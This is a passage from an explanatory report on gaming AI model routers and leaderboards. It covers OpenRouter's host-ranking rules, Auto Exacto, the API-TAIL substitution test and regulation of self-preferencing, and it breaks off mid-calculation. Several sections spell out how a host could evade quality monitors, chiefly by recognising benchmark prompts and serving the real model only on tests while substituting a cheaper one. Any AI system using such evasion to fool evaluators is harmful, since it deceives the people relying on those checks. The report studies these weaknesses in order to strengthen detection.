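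RouterArena takes its questions from 23 public datasets, so router and model developers could train on them. It also charges each router for the actual length of the answers, which rewards using expensive models for questions with short answers. Wang and colleagues propose charging every answer at the model's average cost instead. They also suggest checking whether a router can tell hard questions from easy ones within the same benchmark, so that it can't do well just by recognizing the benchmark.

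*RouteJudge* (Lai, Hu and Ye, 2026) replaces fixed questions with real users. Several routers each recommend a model for the user's prompt, and the user compares answers from the two most recommended models without knowing which model wrote which. Routers get credit if their choice wins. This is harder to prepare for than fixed questions, but it has the usual weaknesses of voting. It also puts unusual choices at a disadvantage, because a model that only one router recommends will seldom be among the two that the user sees. When models are tied for a place, the platform picks the one with fewer past comparisons, which helps newcomers a little.

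None of these benchmarks measures how well a router resists tuning, though this would be fairly easy to test. Researchers could take an open-weight model, train a copy on a router's calibration prompts, and enter both versions as candidates. If the copy is no better on new tasks but gets much more traffic, the difference in traffic directly measures what a developer could gain by gaming the router. This experiment would also answer the first of the Ethereum Foundation project's questions.

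## Hosts of open-weight models on OpenRouter: price, measured quality and model substitution

OpenRouter treats the choice of a model and the choice of the host that runs it as independent decisions, and it has more than 60 hosts. He, Wen and colleagues (2026) counted 27 hosts for GLM-5.2 alone in *You Cannot Pick a Provider from the Price List*.

Hosts don't all run the same model in the same way. Many save money by quantization, storing the model's parameters less precisely so that it needs less memory. A dishonest host could save more by substitution, serving a different or cheaper model than the one it advertises and bills for. How much a host gains from either depends on what OpenRouter measures.

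### The inverse-square price rule

Until at least October 2026, OpenRouter documented a default rule based mostly on price. It set aside hosts that had had significant outages in the last 30 seconds, then picked one of the cheapest remaining hosts at random, giving each a weight of one divided by the square of its price. If host i charges p(i), its share of the requests is

share(i) = (1/p(i)²) / Σ (1/p(j)²).

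Hosts that charge $1, $2 and $3 per million tokens have weights of 1, 1/4 and 1/9, so they get about 73%, 18% and 8% of the requests. If two hosts charge the same and one cuts its price by 10%, its share rises from 50% to 55%, but its revenue hardly changes because each request brings in 10% less.

With many hosts, one host's price barely affects the total of the weights, so its profit is roughly proportional to

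(p − c)/p²,

where c is its cost per million tokens. This is highest when the price is twice the cost, and the profit is then proportional to 1/c. A host that cuts its costs by 20% can therefore increase its profit by 25%. The formula has no term for quality, so the host gains just as much by serving a worse model as by writing more efficient software, at least until customers notice.

### The default rule since November 2026

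By late November, OpenRouter's *Provider Routing* described a different default rule. OpenRouter now compares hosts on several measurements from recent traffic:

- the price that customers actually pay, including discounts for text the host has recently processed
- how fast the host generates text, and how long it takes to start
- how often it turns requests away because it is full
- how often requests fail because of the host
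- whether its tool calls are well formed

OpenRouter splits most of the traffic among the hosts close to the best one. It still sends a small share to those far behind, as a form of exploration traffic, so that it notices if they improve. A host with far more errors than its competitors gets no traffic until it recovers.

OpenRouter doesn't publish how much weight it gives each of these measurements. Under the old rule, a host could work out exactly what it would gain from a price cut. Now it has to experiment, although this shouldn't take long, because OpenRouter says the routing reacts within minutes.

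The new rule makes it harder for a host to win traffic with a low price and poor service. But its only measure of what the model writes is whether tool calls are well formed. A smaller model is usually cheaper to run and faster, so a host that secretly substituted one could score better on most of the listed measures. If the smaller model formats its tool calls properly, the default rule might never penalize the host for worse translations or legal summaries.

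### How Auto Exacto works

OpenRouter also tests hosts for requests that involve tools. *Provider Variance* (Clark, 2025) introduced the first version, Exacto, which covered five models. OpenRouter chose its hosts by hand, based on how accurately and how often they called tools and how often customers had blocked them. Customers had to add a suffix to the model's name to use Exacto.

In March 2026 OpenRouter launched an automatic version that is on by default, as Oliva (2026), in *Auto Exacto*, describes. OpenRouter now documents the process in some detail:

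1. It measures each host's throughput, the number of tokens per second, on real requests.
2. It checks every tool call in real traffic for three kinds of error. The call may not be valid JSON (a standard format for data), it may name a tool that doesn't exist, or its fields may not match the tool's schema. A request with five calls counts as one error if any of them is wrong.
3. It regularly runs two benchmarks on each host. GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions with multiple-choice answers. In Tau2-Bench Airline, a language model plays a customer, and the tested model has to help by using an airline's tools. The score depends partly on whether the airline's database ends up in the right state.
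4. It combines each host's benchmark results over a rolling window of 32 days. A run counts only if it includes at least 50 GPQA questions or 45 airline tasks.
5. It compares the result with a cutoff, which is the median score of all hosts during roughly the first 21 days of testing that model, minus two standard deviations.
6. It deranks any host that falls below the cutoff on at least one signal, moving it to the back of the list. Hosts with too little data go in the middle.

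Within each of the three groups, the usual order applies. Oliva reports that OpenRouter recalculates everything about every five minutes and saves the medians and cutoffs, so staff can later see why a host was deranked at a particular time. The benchmark scores and error rates are public on each model's page. Customers who prefer the cheapest host can opt out by sorting by price.

A host therefore knows much more about its ranking than a site owner knows about a site's ranking on Google. It can see its own scores and its competitors', and it knows roughly what to fix. But a new host may struggle to get out of the middle group. According to a June 2026 version of OpenRouter's *Provider Integration*, a host needs at least 200 tool requests within two hours before OpenRouter can evaluate it, and hosts with good records get priority for those requests.

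### A cutoff from the first three weeks

At launch, Auto Exacto compared each host with the others serving the same model at the time. In June, OpenRouter deranked a host if its benchmark score was more than one standard deviation below the current median. The margins were 1.5 standard deviations for throughput and two for successful tool calls, and OpenRouter needed at least four hosts to set a cutoff. OpenRouter has since switched to the wider margin and the fixed baseline for benchmarks.

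The fixed baseline catches a faulty update that all the hosts install. The old method would have missed it, because the hosts' scores would fall together and none would look unusual compared with the rest. With the fixed baseline, a host also can't drop below the cutoff just because its competitors got better.

However, the first three weeks are a bad time to set a standard. Oliva says hosts differ most right after a model's release, when their software still needs fixing. Suppose the median score in that period is 70 and the standard deviation is 5, so the cutoff is 60. A few months later, nearly all hosts score about 75. A host that falls to 62 is now far behind, but it stays above the cutoff and loses no traffic for it.

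Chance also affects a host's measured quality. If its true success rate on the airline tasks is 70%, a single run of 45 tasks has a standard error of about 7 points. Combining a month of runs reduces this error. A margin of two standard deviations is sensible for avoiding false alarms, but a moderately degraded host will also pass.

### First results

Oliva compared the new routing with the old price-based rule for four models over about two days in March.

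| Model | Change in tool-call error rate | Airline benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | −88% | In line with the developer's own service |
| GLM-4.7 | −80% | In line with the developer's own service |
| gpt-oss-120b | −36% (from 5.6% to 3.5%) | From 53% to 55% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −16% | From 69% to 74% |

For the GLM models, the error rate fell from about 8% to about 1%. This matters a lot to an agent that makes many calls in a row. If errors are independent, the drop raises the chance of completing a task with 20 tool requests without an error from 19% to 82%.

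Some of the change could have other causes, because the comparison was short and OpenRouter did not assign requests to the two rules at random. But a drop of 80% or more is hard to explain by other causes. The benchmark gains are weaker evidence, because Auto Exacto uses the same benchmark to choose hosts. DeepSeek's higher score shows that the selection worked as intended, but not that the chosen hosts were better at anything else.

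### Faulty software and cost-cutting

Oliva reports that OpenRouter found no measurable effect of quantization alone on the quality of tool calls, although customers often blame it for poor results. The more common cause was the tool-call parser, the software that turns the model's text into a structured call. Each new model writes its calls a little differently, and a parser that misreads them can ruin good output. Moonshot, the Chinese company that develops the Kimi models, supplied code for two popular inference engines (the programs that run models) on the day it released Kimi K2, but getting everything right still took weeks more work.

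The timing supports this explanation. Clark describes large differences between hosts of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, six days after its release. These differences had mostly disappeared by September. Hosts that were lowering quality to save money would have had no reason to stop after a month. DeepInfra, the only host that compressed DeepSeek 3.1 to four bits per parameter, did about as well as the others.

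Clark also wrote that OpenRouter did not believe any of its hosts had ever intentionally compromised a model's quality. OpenRouter knows these companies well, but it also depends on them and earns money from their sales, so it has an interest in defending them. Careful model substitution also would not show up as a parser bug. There is good evidence that software faults explain most of the differences OpenRouter has noticed, but that evidence is less informative about differences someone has tried to hide.

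### What a higher price buys

In 2026, he and colleagues measured hosts from the outside by buying access through a public marketplace. They sent each request to one named host and turned off the feature that automatically redirects failed requests to another host. For each of 21 combinations of a model and a benchmark, they calculated the correlation, from −1 to 1, between hosts' prices and their performance.

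| Price compared with | Median correlation |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | +0.05 |
| Response time | −0.61 |
| Availability | 0.00 |

More expensive hosts were faster in all 21 cases, mainly because they generated each token more quickly. They were not more accurate. The correlation between price and accuracy was −0.22 in the earliest measurements and +0.05 in the latest, which suggests no stable relationship.

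Most hosts of the same model were about equally accurate, but a few failed badly on particular tasks. The clearest failures were among hosts of Llama 3.3 70B, an older open-weight model from Meta.

| Benchmark | All hosts | DeepInfra, $0.21 per million tokens | Cloudflare, $1.27 per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 56–96% | 96% | 56% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 63–84% | 84% | 63% |
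| MMLU (general knowledge) | 78–84% | 81% | 78% |

The cheapest host did very well, while one that cost six times as much failed nearly half of the math questions. A customer who tested only general knowledge would have seen a three-point difference, which could easily be chance with 150 questions. This is a serious problem for any selector that relies on one or two benchmarks, including Auto Exacto.

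He and his colleagues don't know why this happened. In an early run of their own, they allowed too few tokens for the answers, and a strong model looked badly degraded until they raised the limit. A host can make the same mistake without intending to cheat anyone.

### Choosing hosts by measurement

The same team tested a simple alternative to choosing a host by price alone. For each model and task, this rule picks the cheapest host that is available more than 90% of the time and whose accuracy is within five percentage points of the most accurate host's.

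| Rule | Average accuracy | Cost compared with the cheapest host | Cases where the host was too inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest host | 91% | 1.00 | 28% |
| Random host | 92% | 2.19 | 22% |
| Most expensive host | 92% | 3.67 | 17% |
| Cheapest acceptable host | 94% | 1.57 | 0% |

The zero in the last row is guaranteed, because the team picked and judged the hosts using the same measurements. In a fairer test, it picked hosts from one round of measurements and judged them in a later round. The chosen host was still accurate enough in all nine cases, while the cheapest host was in seven and the most expensive in six.

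The savings come with slower responses. The slowest 5% of responses from the cheapest acceptable host took a median of 7.8 times as long to arrive as those from the fastest acceptable host. This doesn't matter for a program that runs overnight, but it would annoy someone waiting for a chatbot to reply.

Measurements also go out of date. After 13 days, the best choice had changed in 4 of 17 cases, usually because a host had become available or unavailable. The team therefore built FACET, a system that tests a cheap host with its own questions before sending it any users. Until the host passes on a given task, FACET sends users to a more expensive, trusted host. In a 36-hour trial with 12 hosts of Llama 3.3 70B, FACET moved most of the traffic to a host that charged a fifth as much. The total bill, including testing, was 57% lower than it would have been with the trusted host. No host got worse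 during the trial, so it didn't show whether FACET would detect a decline.

Testing a host before sending it users' requests protects users better than ordinary exploration traffic, which reveals a bad host by giving people bad answers. But if the tests differ from real requests, the host may be able to tell them apart.

### Serving test prompts differently

OpenRouter names the public benchmarks that Auto Exacto uses and describes its settings. The airline tasks all use the same set of tools, so a host could recognize most of them with a simple text search. It could then run the test prompts on the full model and everything else on a cheaper one. Google removed BMW from its search results for similar cloaking, in which a site shows Google's crawler a different page from the one visitors see.

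A host that substitutes a cheaper model would lose little of the saving by running the full model on tests. Suppose it receives a million requests a month, of which 5,000 are tests, and each request costs 1 cent on the full model and 0.4 cents on the substitute. Substituting every request would save $6,000 a month, and running the full model on the tests would reduce that saving by only $30.

In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) examined this evasion, quantization, and the use of a substitute model for some randomly chosen requests. They found that checks based only on the text of the answers had serious limitations, especially against subtle substitution or a host that adapts to the test. Checks based on the probabilities a model gives to each token were stronger, but many hosts don't provide those probabilities. The paper also discusses secure hardware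 that can prove which program a computer is running, though a host would have to agree to use it.

Signals from all real traffic are harder to evade, because hosts have no special requests to recognize. But these signals measure speed and formatting, and the error rate covers only requests in which the model produced structured tool calls. If a parser fails completely and the tool call appears as ordinary text, OpenRouter records the problem but does not count it as an invalid call.

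Suppose two hosts each receive 100 requests that need a tool:

| | Host A | Host B |
|---|---|---|
| Structured calls | 100 | 60 |
| Malformed structured calls | 4 | 1 |
| Calls left as ordinary text | 0 | 40 |
| Error rate | 4% | 1.7% |
| Usable calls | 96 | 59 |

Host B has the lower error rate although it fails ten times as often. The airline benchmark should detect the fault if it also affects the test prompts. OpenRouter could detect it more directly by also comparing how often each host calls a tool, as it did when it chose hosts for the original Exacto.

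There is no public evidence that a host on OpenRouter has served test prompts differently from ordinary ones. OpenRouter could make this harder to do by mixing fresh test questions into ordinary traffic. Ordinary conversations could also serve as the test.

### Detecting substitution with API-TAIL

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this kind, developed at the company TokenRhythm Technologies, to detect a host that answers a small share of requests with another model. This is difficult because honest hosts also differ from one another. They may use a different temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, or discourage the model from repeating itself, usually without telling anyone.

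Because the model is open-weight, the auditor can run a copy of it. The test then works as follows:

1. The auditor sends the host 200 ordinary prompts and collects one answer to each.
2. The copy calculates how surprising it finds each token of each answer. A token is more surprising if the copy gave it a lower probability.
3. For each answer, the auditor adds up how much more surprising the tokens were than expected and divides by the standard deviation: z = Σ(surprise − expected surprise) / √(Σ variance).
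4. The auditor finds the temperature at which the z-scores of all the answers add up to about zero. This removes differences that affect every answer, such as an unusual temperature setting.
5. The auditor counts the answers that still have a z-score above 3. These are the answers that the claimed model probably didn't write.
6. The auditor compares this count with a limit based on honest answers. To set the limit, Mei and colleagues ran the model themselves with 16 to 19 legitimate combinations of settings and used the one that produced the most unusual answers. The limit was between five and eight answers out of 200.

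A substitute model that handles 10% of the requests produces about 20 of the 200 answers. If enough of those are unusual for the claimed model, the number of unusual answers exceeds the limit, even though the other 180 look normal.

The team tested 26 OpenRouter endpoints, each one host's version of one model, that it considered honest. The false-alarm rate was below 2% for 24 of them and at most 6.9% for the other two. To measure detection, the team created mixtures in which 10% of the answers were real answers from a substitute model and the rest came from the claimed model. The table shows how often an audit of 200 requests detected the substitution.

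| Claimed model | Substitute | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from another host | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 89% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
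| Gemma-4-31B-it | Qwen3.8-27B | 99% | 100% |

Two older tests that the team adapted for comparison never detected a 10% substitution when it tried them on short answers.

The test usually missed one substitute, which was the previous version of the same Qwen model, served by its developer and writing long answers. Even when this substitute answered a quarter of the auditor's 400 requests, the test detected it only 7% of the time. The same version from another host was much easier to detect, so detection depends on how a substitute is run as well as on which model it is.

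This gap may matter less than it seems, because the old version has as many parameters as the new one and a host would save little computing by serving it. The substitutes that would save the most, such as smaller or more efficient models from the same family, were caught at least 73% of the time. A host could still keep the old version to avoid the work of upgrading, and its customers would get worse answers without knowing why.

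An audit costs less than 16 cents in fees and takes a few minutes on one graphics processor, so it is easy to repeat. If each audit has a 33% chance of detecting a substitution, three independent audits have a 70% chance of detecting it at least once. But repetition also makes an honest host more likely to fail at least one audit, and it doesn't help against a substitute that the test can't detect.

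A failed audit doesn't prove fraud, however. One host openly adds its own standing instructions to every request, and the test flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. The team also couldn't confirm that the 26 endpoints it treated as honest were honest. It chose them based on their documentation and a short check of whether they followed the temperature setting. OpenRouter could reasonably use a test like this to decide which hosts to question, but not to derank them automatically.

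### Conformance tests from model developers

A model's developer knows best how the model should behave, so it can publish a test for other hosts. Moonshot published the K2 Vendor Verifier for Kimi K2. It sends the same tool requests to Moonshot's own service and to other hosts, then compares how often the model calls a tool and whether the calls match the schema. Clark notes that OpenRouter found similar differences between Kimi K2 hosts in real traffic.

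Unlike an ordinary benchmark, a conformance test checks whether a host behaves like a reference service, which makes it good at finding faulty parsers. If the official service calls a tool for 40% of the prompts and another host does so for only 25%, something is probably wrong, even if all of the second host's calls are valid. Honest hosts can run the test themselves and fix the problem before customers complain.

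The developer usually sells access to the model too, so it sets a test for its competitors in which its own service is right by definition. Its service may also have settings that aren't part of the published model. Mei and colleagues found that the developer's own endpoint for Qwen3.8-27B apparently penalizes words that have already appeared, so they included such penalties in their list of legitimate settings. When they left the penalties out as an experiment, the test wrongly flagged that endpoint in 27% of audits with short answers. A host that runs the published model faithfully could fail to match the developer's service for the same reason.

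Publishing the test prompts also has a drawback, since a dishonest host can recognize them. OpenRouter faced the same tradeoff in June, when it told hosts that they would soon be able to run its benchmarks themselves. If most failures are software bugs, the benefit of letting hosts find them probably outweighs the help this gives to cheats, as long as OpenRouter also keeps some tests private.

### The token-volume ranking

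OpenRouter also ranks models by usage. Its *AI Model Rankings* (2026) adds up the tokens each model processes, in both prompts and answers. This has the advantage of reflecting what people do in real work rather than how they vote in a comparison. The ranking can change quickly: by mid-September, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna was first, ahead of the open models that had filled the top five when Mills looked in August.

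Offering a model for free is one way to raise its position in OpenRouter's ranking. In mid-September, the free version of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra was ninth, with 3.4 trillion tokens, ahead of Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash with 2.4 trillion. People may use a free model for tasks they wouldn't pay for. OpenRouter ranks free and paid versions separately, so free traffic doesn't raise the paid version's position.

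A model can also climb by writing more. This has a surprisingly large effect when an agent uses the model, because the agent usually sends the earlier answers back to the model at every step. Suppose a task starts with a prompt of 3,000 tokens and takes ten steps, and each answer becomes part of all later prompts. With answers of 500 tokens, the whole task uses

10 × 3,000 + 45 × 500 + 10 × 500 = 57,500 tokens.

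The first term is the original prompt, the second is the earlier answers, which the model rereads, and the third is the new text. Doubling the length of the answers to 1,000 tokens brings the total to 85,000. This adds 48% to the model's token volume, although new text was only 9% of the original total, and the model rises in the ranking without gaining users. Two models can also differ in volume when they write the same text, because one may split it into more tokens.

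OpenRouter states most of these limits beside the ranking. It says the numbers "measure adoption, not quality", that they cover only traffic through OpenRouter, and that token totals don't measure requests, users or spending. It also warns that models differ in how much they write and how they divide text into tokens, so a higher total doesn't mean that people prefer a model for a given task. The warnings are unusually clear, but a news report or an advertisement can easily repeat the ranking without them.

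A separate list of trending models looks easier to manipulate. It ranks models by their percentage growth over a week and includes any model with at least a million tokens. At 50 cents per million tokens, someone could raise a little-used model from 50,000 tokens to 50 million, a thousandfold increase, for about $25. OpenRouter may filter out suspicious traffic, but it doesn't mention doing so beside the list.

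The same page ranks models for each type of task by their share of spending. Giving a model away can't raise its rank, because a free version brings in no spending, but a paid model that writes long answers can still rise.

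## Paid placement and self-preference: when the selector has an interest in the result

A selector's operator may have its own reasons to prefer one candidate. OpenRouter depends on the hosts it ranks, and Arena sells evaluations to the developers it ranks. In an appendix to their 1998 paper, Brin and Page predicted that search engines funded by advertising would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers".

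"The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine", the 1998 paper that introduced Google, reports that the prototype's first result for "cellular phone" was a study of how phones distract drivers. A search engine that sold advertising to phone companies would have had trouble defending that result to them. The paper also describes a major search engine that did not return a large airline's home page when people searched for the airline by name. The airline had bought an expensive advertisement for that search, which a better engine would have made unnecessary.

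OpenText reportedly sold the top places in its results for particular queries, and after an uproar it ceased to be a viable search engine. Brin and Page worried more about biases too small to cause an uproar, such as an engine adding a little to the scores of friendly companies and subtracting a little from those of competitors. Two years before Google began selling advertisements, they concluded that it was crucial to have a transparent search engine run by academics.

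### Paid placement and paid inclusion

By 2001, several search engines were selling places in their results. The campaign group Commercial Alert complained to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) about seven companies, including Microsoft, AltaVista and AOL Time Warner. In its reply, the FTC (2002) distinguished between two practices:

- In paid placement, a site pays for a higher rank.
- In paid inclusion, a site pays to get into the search engine's index, or to get in sooner, but does not necessarily rank higher.

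FTC staff thought that paid inclusion could help users by giving them more pages to choose from, as long as it did not distort the ranking. They took no formal action against the seven companies but asked search engines to label paid placement clearly, explain any paid inclusion and its effects, and avoid misleading claims about how they chose results. Eleven of the companies' 12 sites already kept paid placements apart from other results, but some used labels such as "Recommended Sites" or "Spotlight".

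The letter cites a survey in which 60% of US internet users had not heard that some search engines took fees to list sites more prominently. Once they knew, 80% said it was important for search engines to disclose this. But 30% said they would be less likely to use an engine that clearly disclosed such payments, and only 10% said they would be more likely to. A search company could therefore lose users by disclosing the payments, and it risked little by not disclosing them as long as most people did not know about the practice.

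In 2013 the FTC wrote to seven general search engines and 17 specialized ones because it had seen a "decline in compliance". According to Search Engine Land's *FTC Updates Search Engine Ad Disclosure Guidelines*, the FTC advised search engines to mark advertisements with more visible shading, a prominent border or both. They should also put a clear label above the advertisements or at their upper left, and use the same wording everywhere. A voice assistant should say aloud when it is reading an advertisement. The advice on paid inclusion stayed vague, and an FTC official told Search Engine Land that the agency would have to prove deception if it took a company to court.

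Paid inclusion could distort model selection more than it distorted search. A search engine indexed a huge number of pages, so inclusion guaranteed very little traffic. A router often chooses among a handful of models, so inclusion may be most of what a developer needs. A developer could also pay indirectly, for example by giving the router's owner free credits or a rebate. There is no public evidence that any developer has done so.

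### Whether people notice the labels

In December 2013, Lewandowski, Kerkmann and colleagues showed pictures of Google results pages to 1,000 people representative of Germany's internet users and asked them to mark either all the advertisements or all the unpaid results. They reported the study in *An Empirical Investigation on Search Engine Ad Disclosure* (2017).

| Results page | What participants had to mark | Marked everything correctly |
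|---|---|---|
| Blurred page, showing only the layout | Advertisements | 25.8% |
| Taxes | Advertisements | 35.0% |
| "Buy glasses" | Unpaid results | 19.0% |
| "Vivienne Westwood" | Advertisements | 15.8% |
| "Buy laptop" | Unpaid results | 7.6% |

This was a strict test, since a participant who missed one advertisement failed the whole page. A better measure of the harm is the share of people who mistook an advertisement for an unpaid result, which was 28% on the glasses page and 29% on the laptop page. About 91% of participants rated their search skills as good or very good, but on most pages these ratings were not significantly related to how well they did. In a related experiment, people who could not tell the two kinds of result apart chose advertisements about twice as often as people who could.

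The FTC commissioned a test with 48 consumers, and *Analyzing Advertising Labels* reports that more noticeable, better-placed labels can help people recognize paid results. But advertisers pay for each click, so a search engine that makes its labels clearer may lose money.

### The Google Shopping case

The FTC's letters concern payments from other companies, so they don't cover a search engine promoting its own services. Google did this openly at first. Hyman, Rahmati and Franklyn (2026), in *Remedies for Self-Preferencing*, quote a 2007 talk in which the Google executive Marissa Mayer explained why Google put the link to its own finance site first. She said it seemed only fair because "we do all the work for the search page".

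In June 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for favoring its own price comparison service in 13 European countries. According to the Commission's *Antitrust* (2017), Google wrote in an internal document in 2006 that the service's first version, Froogle, "simply doesn't work". From 2008, Google exempted its own service from the ranking algorithm and showed it at or near the top of the results. The algorithm still applied to rival services, and some of its criteria demoted them. On average, even the highest-ranked rival appeared on page four.

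Hardly anyone looks at page four. About 95% of clicks on unpaid results go to the ten on the first page, and about 1% go to the first result on page two. Position matters as well as quality, since moving the top result to third place halves its clicks. After Google introduced the practice, traffic to its own service grew 45-fold in the United Kingdom and 35-fold in Germany. Some rivals suddenly lost 85% of their traffic in the United Kingdom and up to 92% in Germany. These were the rivals for which the Commission found specific evidence, so they probably lost more than most.

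The FTC had investigated similar complaints and closed its case in 2013 without acting on them. According to Hyman and colleagues, the agency found little merit in the claims about self-preference. People looking for a kettle may well prefer a row of kettles with prices to a link to another comparison site. The better argument against Google is that it exempted its own service from the ranking it applied to competitors, so it never had to find out whether people would have preferred the competitors' services.

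The EU's highest court upheld the fine in September 2024. According to *The Court of Justice upholds the fine of €2.4 billion* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2024), a dominant company does not automatically break competition law by favoring its own products. Google broke it because of the characteristics of the market and the specific circumstances of the case. The judgment therefore does not settle whether a company that owns both a router and some of the models it routes to can legally favor its own models.

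### Auctioning the shopping box

The Commission ordered Google to treat rival services and its own equally within 90 days, but left Google to decide how. Search Engine Land (2017) reported that Google responded by letting comparison services buy places in the box of shopping results. Google also turned its own comparison site into a separate business unit that bids against them.

In an open letter quoted in PYMNTS's *EU Google Shopping Still Not Playing Fair Claim Competitors*, rivals objected that Google's bids were "paid from one Google pocket into another". Suppose a shop pays a comparison service 50 cents for a click, and the service had to bid 40 cents for the place. A rival service keeps 10 cents and pays the other 40 to Google, its competitor. Google's own service also keeps 10 cents on paper, but Google as a whole keeps all 50, even though the auction treats both bidders equally.

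The evidence on whether the remedy worked is mixed. Google's share of British shopping advertisements fell from about 68% in 2018 to 51% in 2019, then rose to 53% in 2022, according to figures from the analytics company Searchmetrics in MediaPost's *Google Still Serves More Than Half of UK Shopping*. Google told Euronews (2024) that its changes had generated billions of clicks for more than 800 comparison services. But Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, said she still did not see much traffic for rivals, according to Wordtracker's *EU’s antitrust chief says Google’s shopping remedy not working*. Both could be right, because a shopper who clicks an offer that a rival placed in the box can go straight to the shop without visiting the rival's site.

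Hyman and colleagues compared results pages in three European countries with those in the United States, then used an online simulation to see what people would click on. The remedies clearly changed the pages' layout and labels, but had only a modest effect on clicks to rivals. Well-known rivals and those in better positions gained more. Part of the study's funding came from Fairsearch, a group of Google's competitors that lobbied for antitrust action and would benefit from a finding that the remedies were too weak. Still, the result is plausible, since a company that loses one advantage on its own page can redesign the rest.

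### Ranking rules in Europe and Britain

The EU now has a simpler rule. Since March 2024, the Digital Markets Act has prohibited designated "gatekeepers" from ranking their own services above similar services from other companies. On 23 July 2026, the Commission decided in *Case DMA.100193* (2026) that Google Search was breaking this rule. It fined Google €460 million for this, out of a total of €890 million that day.

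Rijo (2026), in *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision*, explains the Commission's test. A gatekeeper breaks the rule if

1. it offers a service that is distinct from its search engine and appears in or beside the results,
2. other companies offer similar services that also appear there, and
3. it treats its own service more favorably.

The Commission found nine such services, including flights, hotels and a solitaire game that people can play on the results page. It does not count the game as a search result because Google programs it rather than finding it by searching the web. The decision does not cover AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google shows above many results.

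The same test would fit a company that routes requests between its own models and its competitors'. But the rule applies only to services the Commission has designated. Google's 2023 designation covers eight services, including Search, YouTube and Chrome, none of them an AI assistant.

The 2019 EU regulation on describing ranking parameters, Regulation 2019/1150, covers many more companies but requires less of them. It applies to online marketplaces as well as search engines. If a business can pay to improve its rank, Article 5 also requires the marketplace or search engine to explain how payment affects ranking. Another article requires both to disclose any special treatment of their own products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed repealing most of the regulation because newer laws overlap with it.

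In October 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority gave Google a special status that lets the authority set rules for Google's search engine. In January 2026, the authority proposed requiring Google to rank results fairly, be open about how it ranks them, and handle complaints from businesses properly.

No court or regulator seems to have applied any of these rules to model selection, so the last two columns of the table are inferences from what the rules cover.

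| Rule | Model routers | Leaderboards |
|---|---|---|
| EU Regulation 2019/1150, Article 5 | Possibly, if the router is a marketplace where businesses sell to consumers | Probably not, if they only publish a ranking |
| Digital Markets Act, ban on self-preference | Only as part of a gatekeeper's designated service | Only as part of a gatekeeper's designated service |
| British fair-ranking proposal | Not unless the router is part of Google's search engine | No |

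OpenRouter seems the most likely to fall under the 2019 regulation, because hosts sell their services through it. But the regulation protects EU-based businesses that sell to EU consumers, and most of OpenRouter's customers are developers and companies. If a company's router chooses only among the company's own models, there are no outside sellers to protect, so none of these rules would require the company to explain how the router works.

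### The GPT-5 router

The best-known in-house router is ChatGPT's. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it replaced a menu of models with a router that sent most questions to an efficient model and harder ones to a slower reasoning model. The router malfunctioned on the first day, which made GPT-5 seem much less capable than it was. Within about a week, OpenAI brought back an older model, GPT-4o, for paying customers and gave them a menu with "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking" settings.

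In December 2025 OpenAI removed automatic switching between models for users on its free plan and its cheapest paid plan. Those users then got the fast model by default and had to choose the reasoning model themselves.

Figures that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave in August 2025 suggest that the router made free users more expensive to serve, although many users had suspected it was there to save money. The share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day rose from less than 1% to 7%, presumably because few of them had ever used the old menu. Removing the router probably saved OpenAI more money than introducing it did. But the slower answers had reportedly reduced daily use, so many free users may also have preferred the fast model. Outsiders can't tell whether cost or user preference mattered more, because OpenAI has not published how well the router's choices served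 people.

### When a company and its users prefer different models

*Routing, Cascades, and User Choice for LLMs* analyzes this kind of conflict as a game between a company with two models and a subscriber who pays nothing extra per request. The company sets a policy for which model to try first and how often to switch from the standard model to the reasoning model after a failure. The subscriber, who knows this policy, then decides whether to try again after a failure or give up.

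Each attempt with model i costs the company c(i), makes the user wait for a time t(i), and succeeds with probability p(i). If a solved task is worth V to the user, measured in the same units as the wait, then an attempt is worth

V × p(i) − t(i).

When this is positive for both models, the user keeps trying until the task is solved, which takes an average of 1/p(i) attempts. The company therefore prefers the model with the lower c(i)/p(i), while the user prefers the one with the lower t(i)/p(i). In a hypothetical example, these are different models:

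| | Standard model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success per attempt | 30% | 90% |
| Company's cost per attempt | 1 cent | 6 cents |
| User's wait per attempt | 10 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Company's cost per solved task | 3.3 cents | 6.7 cents |
| User's wait per solved task | 33 seconds | 22 seconds |

Both models are worth trying if the user would wait up to 60 seconds for a solution. The company sends the task to the standard model because this halves its costs, even though the reasoning model would give the user a solution sooner.

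Now suppose that a solution is worth only 30 seconds of waiting. An attempt with the standard model is then worth 30 × 0.3 − 10 = −1, so a user who expects to get only that model gives up after the first failure. If losing the user's task costs the company more than about 4.3 cents, the company does best by switching to the reasoning model after 11% of failures, which is just often enough to keep the user from leaving. By the paper's formulas, the user gains nothing by staying rather than giving up, but would do much better by starting with the reasoning model.

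The paper finds that the company usually does best to choose one model for a task and not switch partway through.

### When slowing a model down pays

A company with a fixed subscription price can also save money by making its models slower, so that people give up sooner. An abandoned task also costs the company money, mainly because the user may cancel. The paper proves that if this cost is no more than the lower of the two costs per solved task, slowing the models down can't raise the company's costs and may lower them.

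In the example, that cost is 3.3 cents. Take the user who would wait 60 seconds for a solution. If the company slows the standard model from 10 seconds to just over 18, another attempt is no longer worth the wait, and the user gives up after one failure. The company then pays 1 cent for the attempt and loses P in the 70% of cases where the attempt fails, so its average cost is

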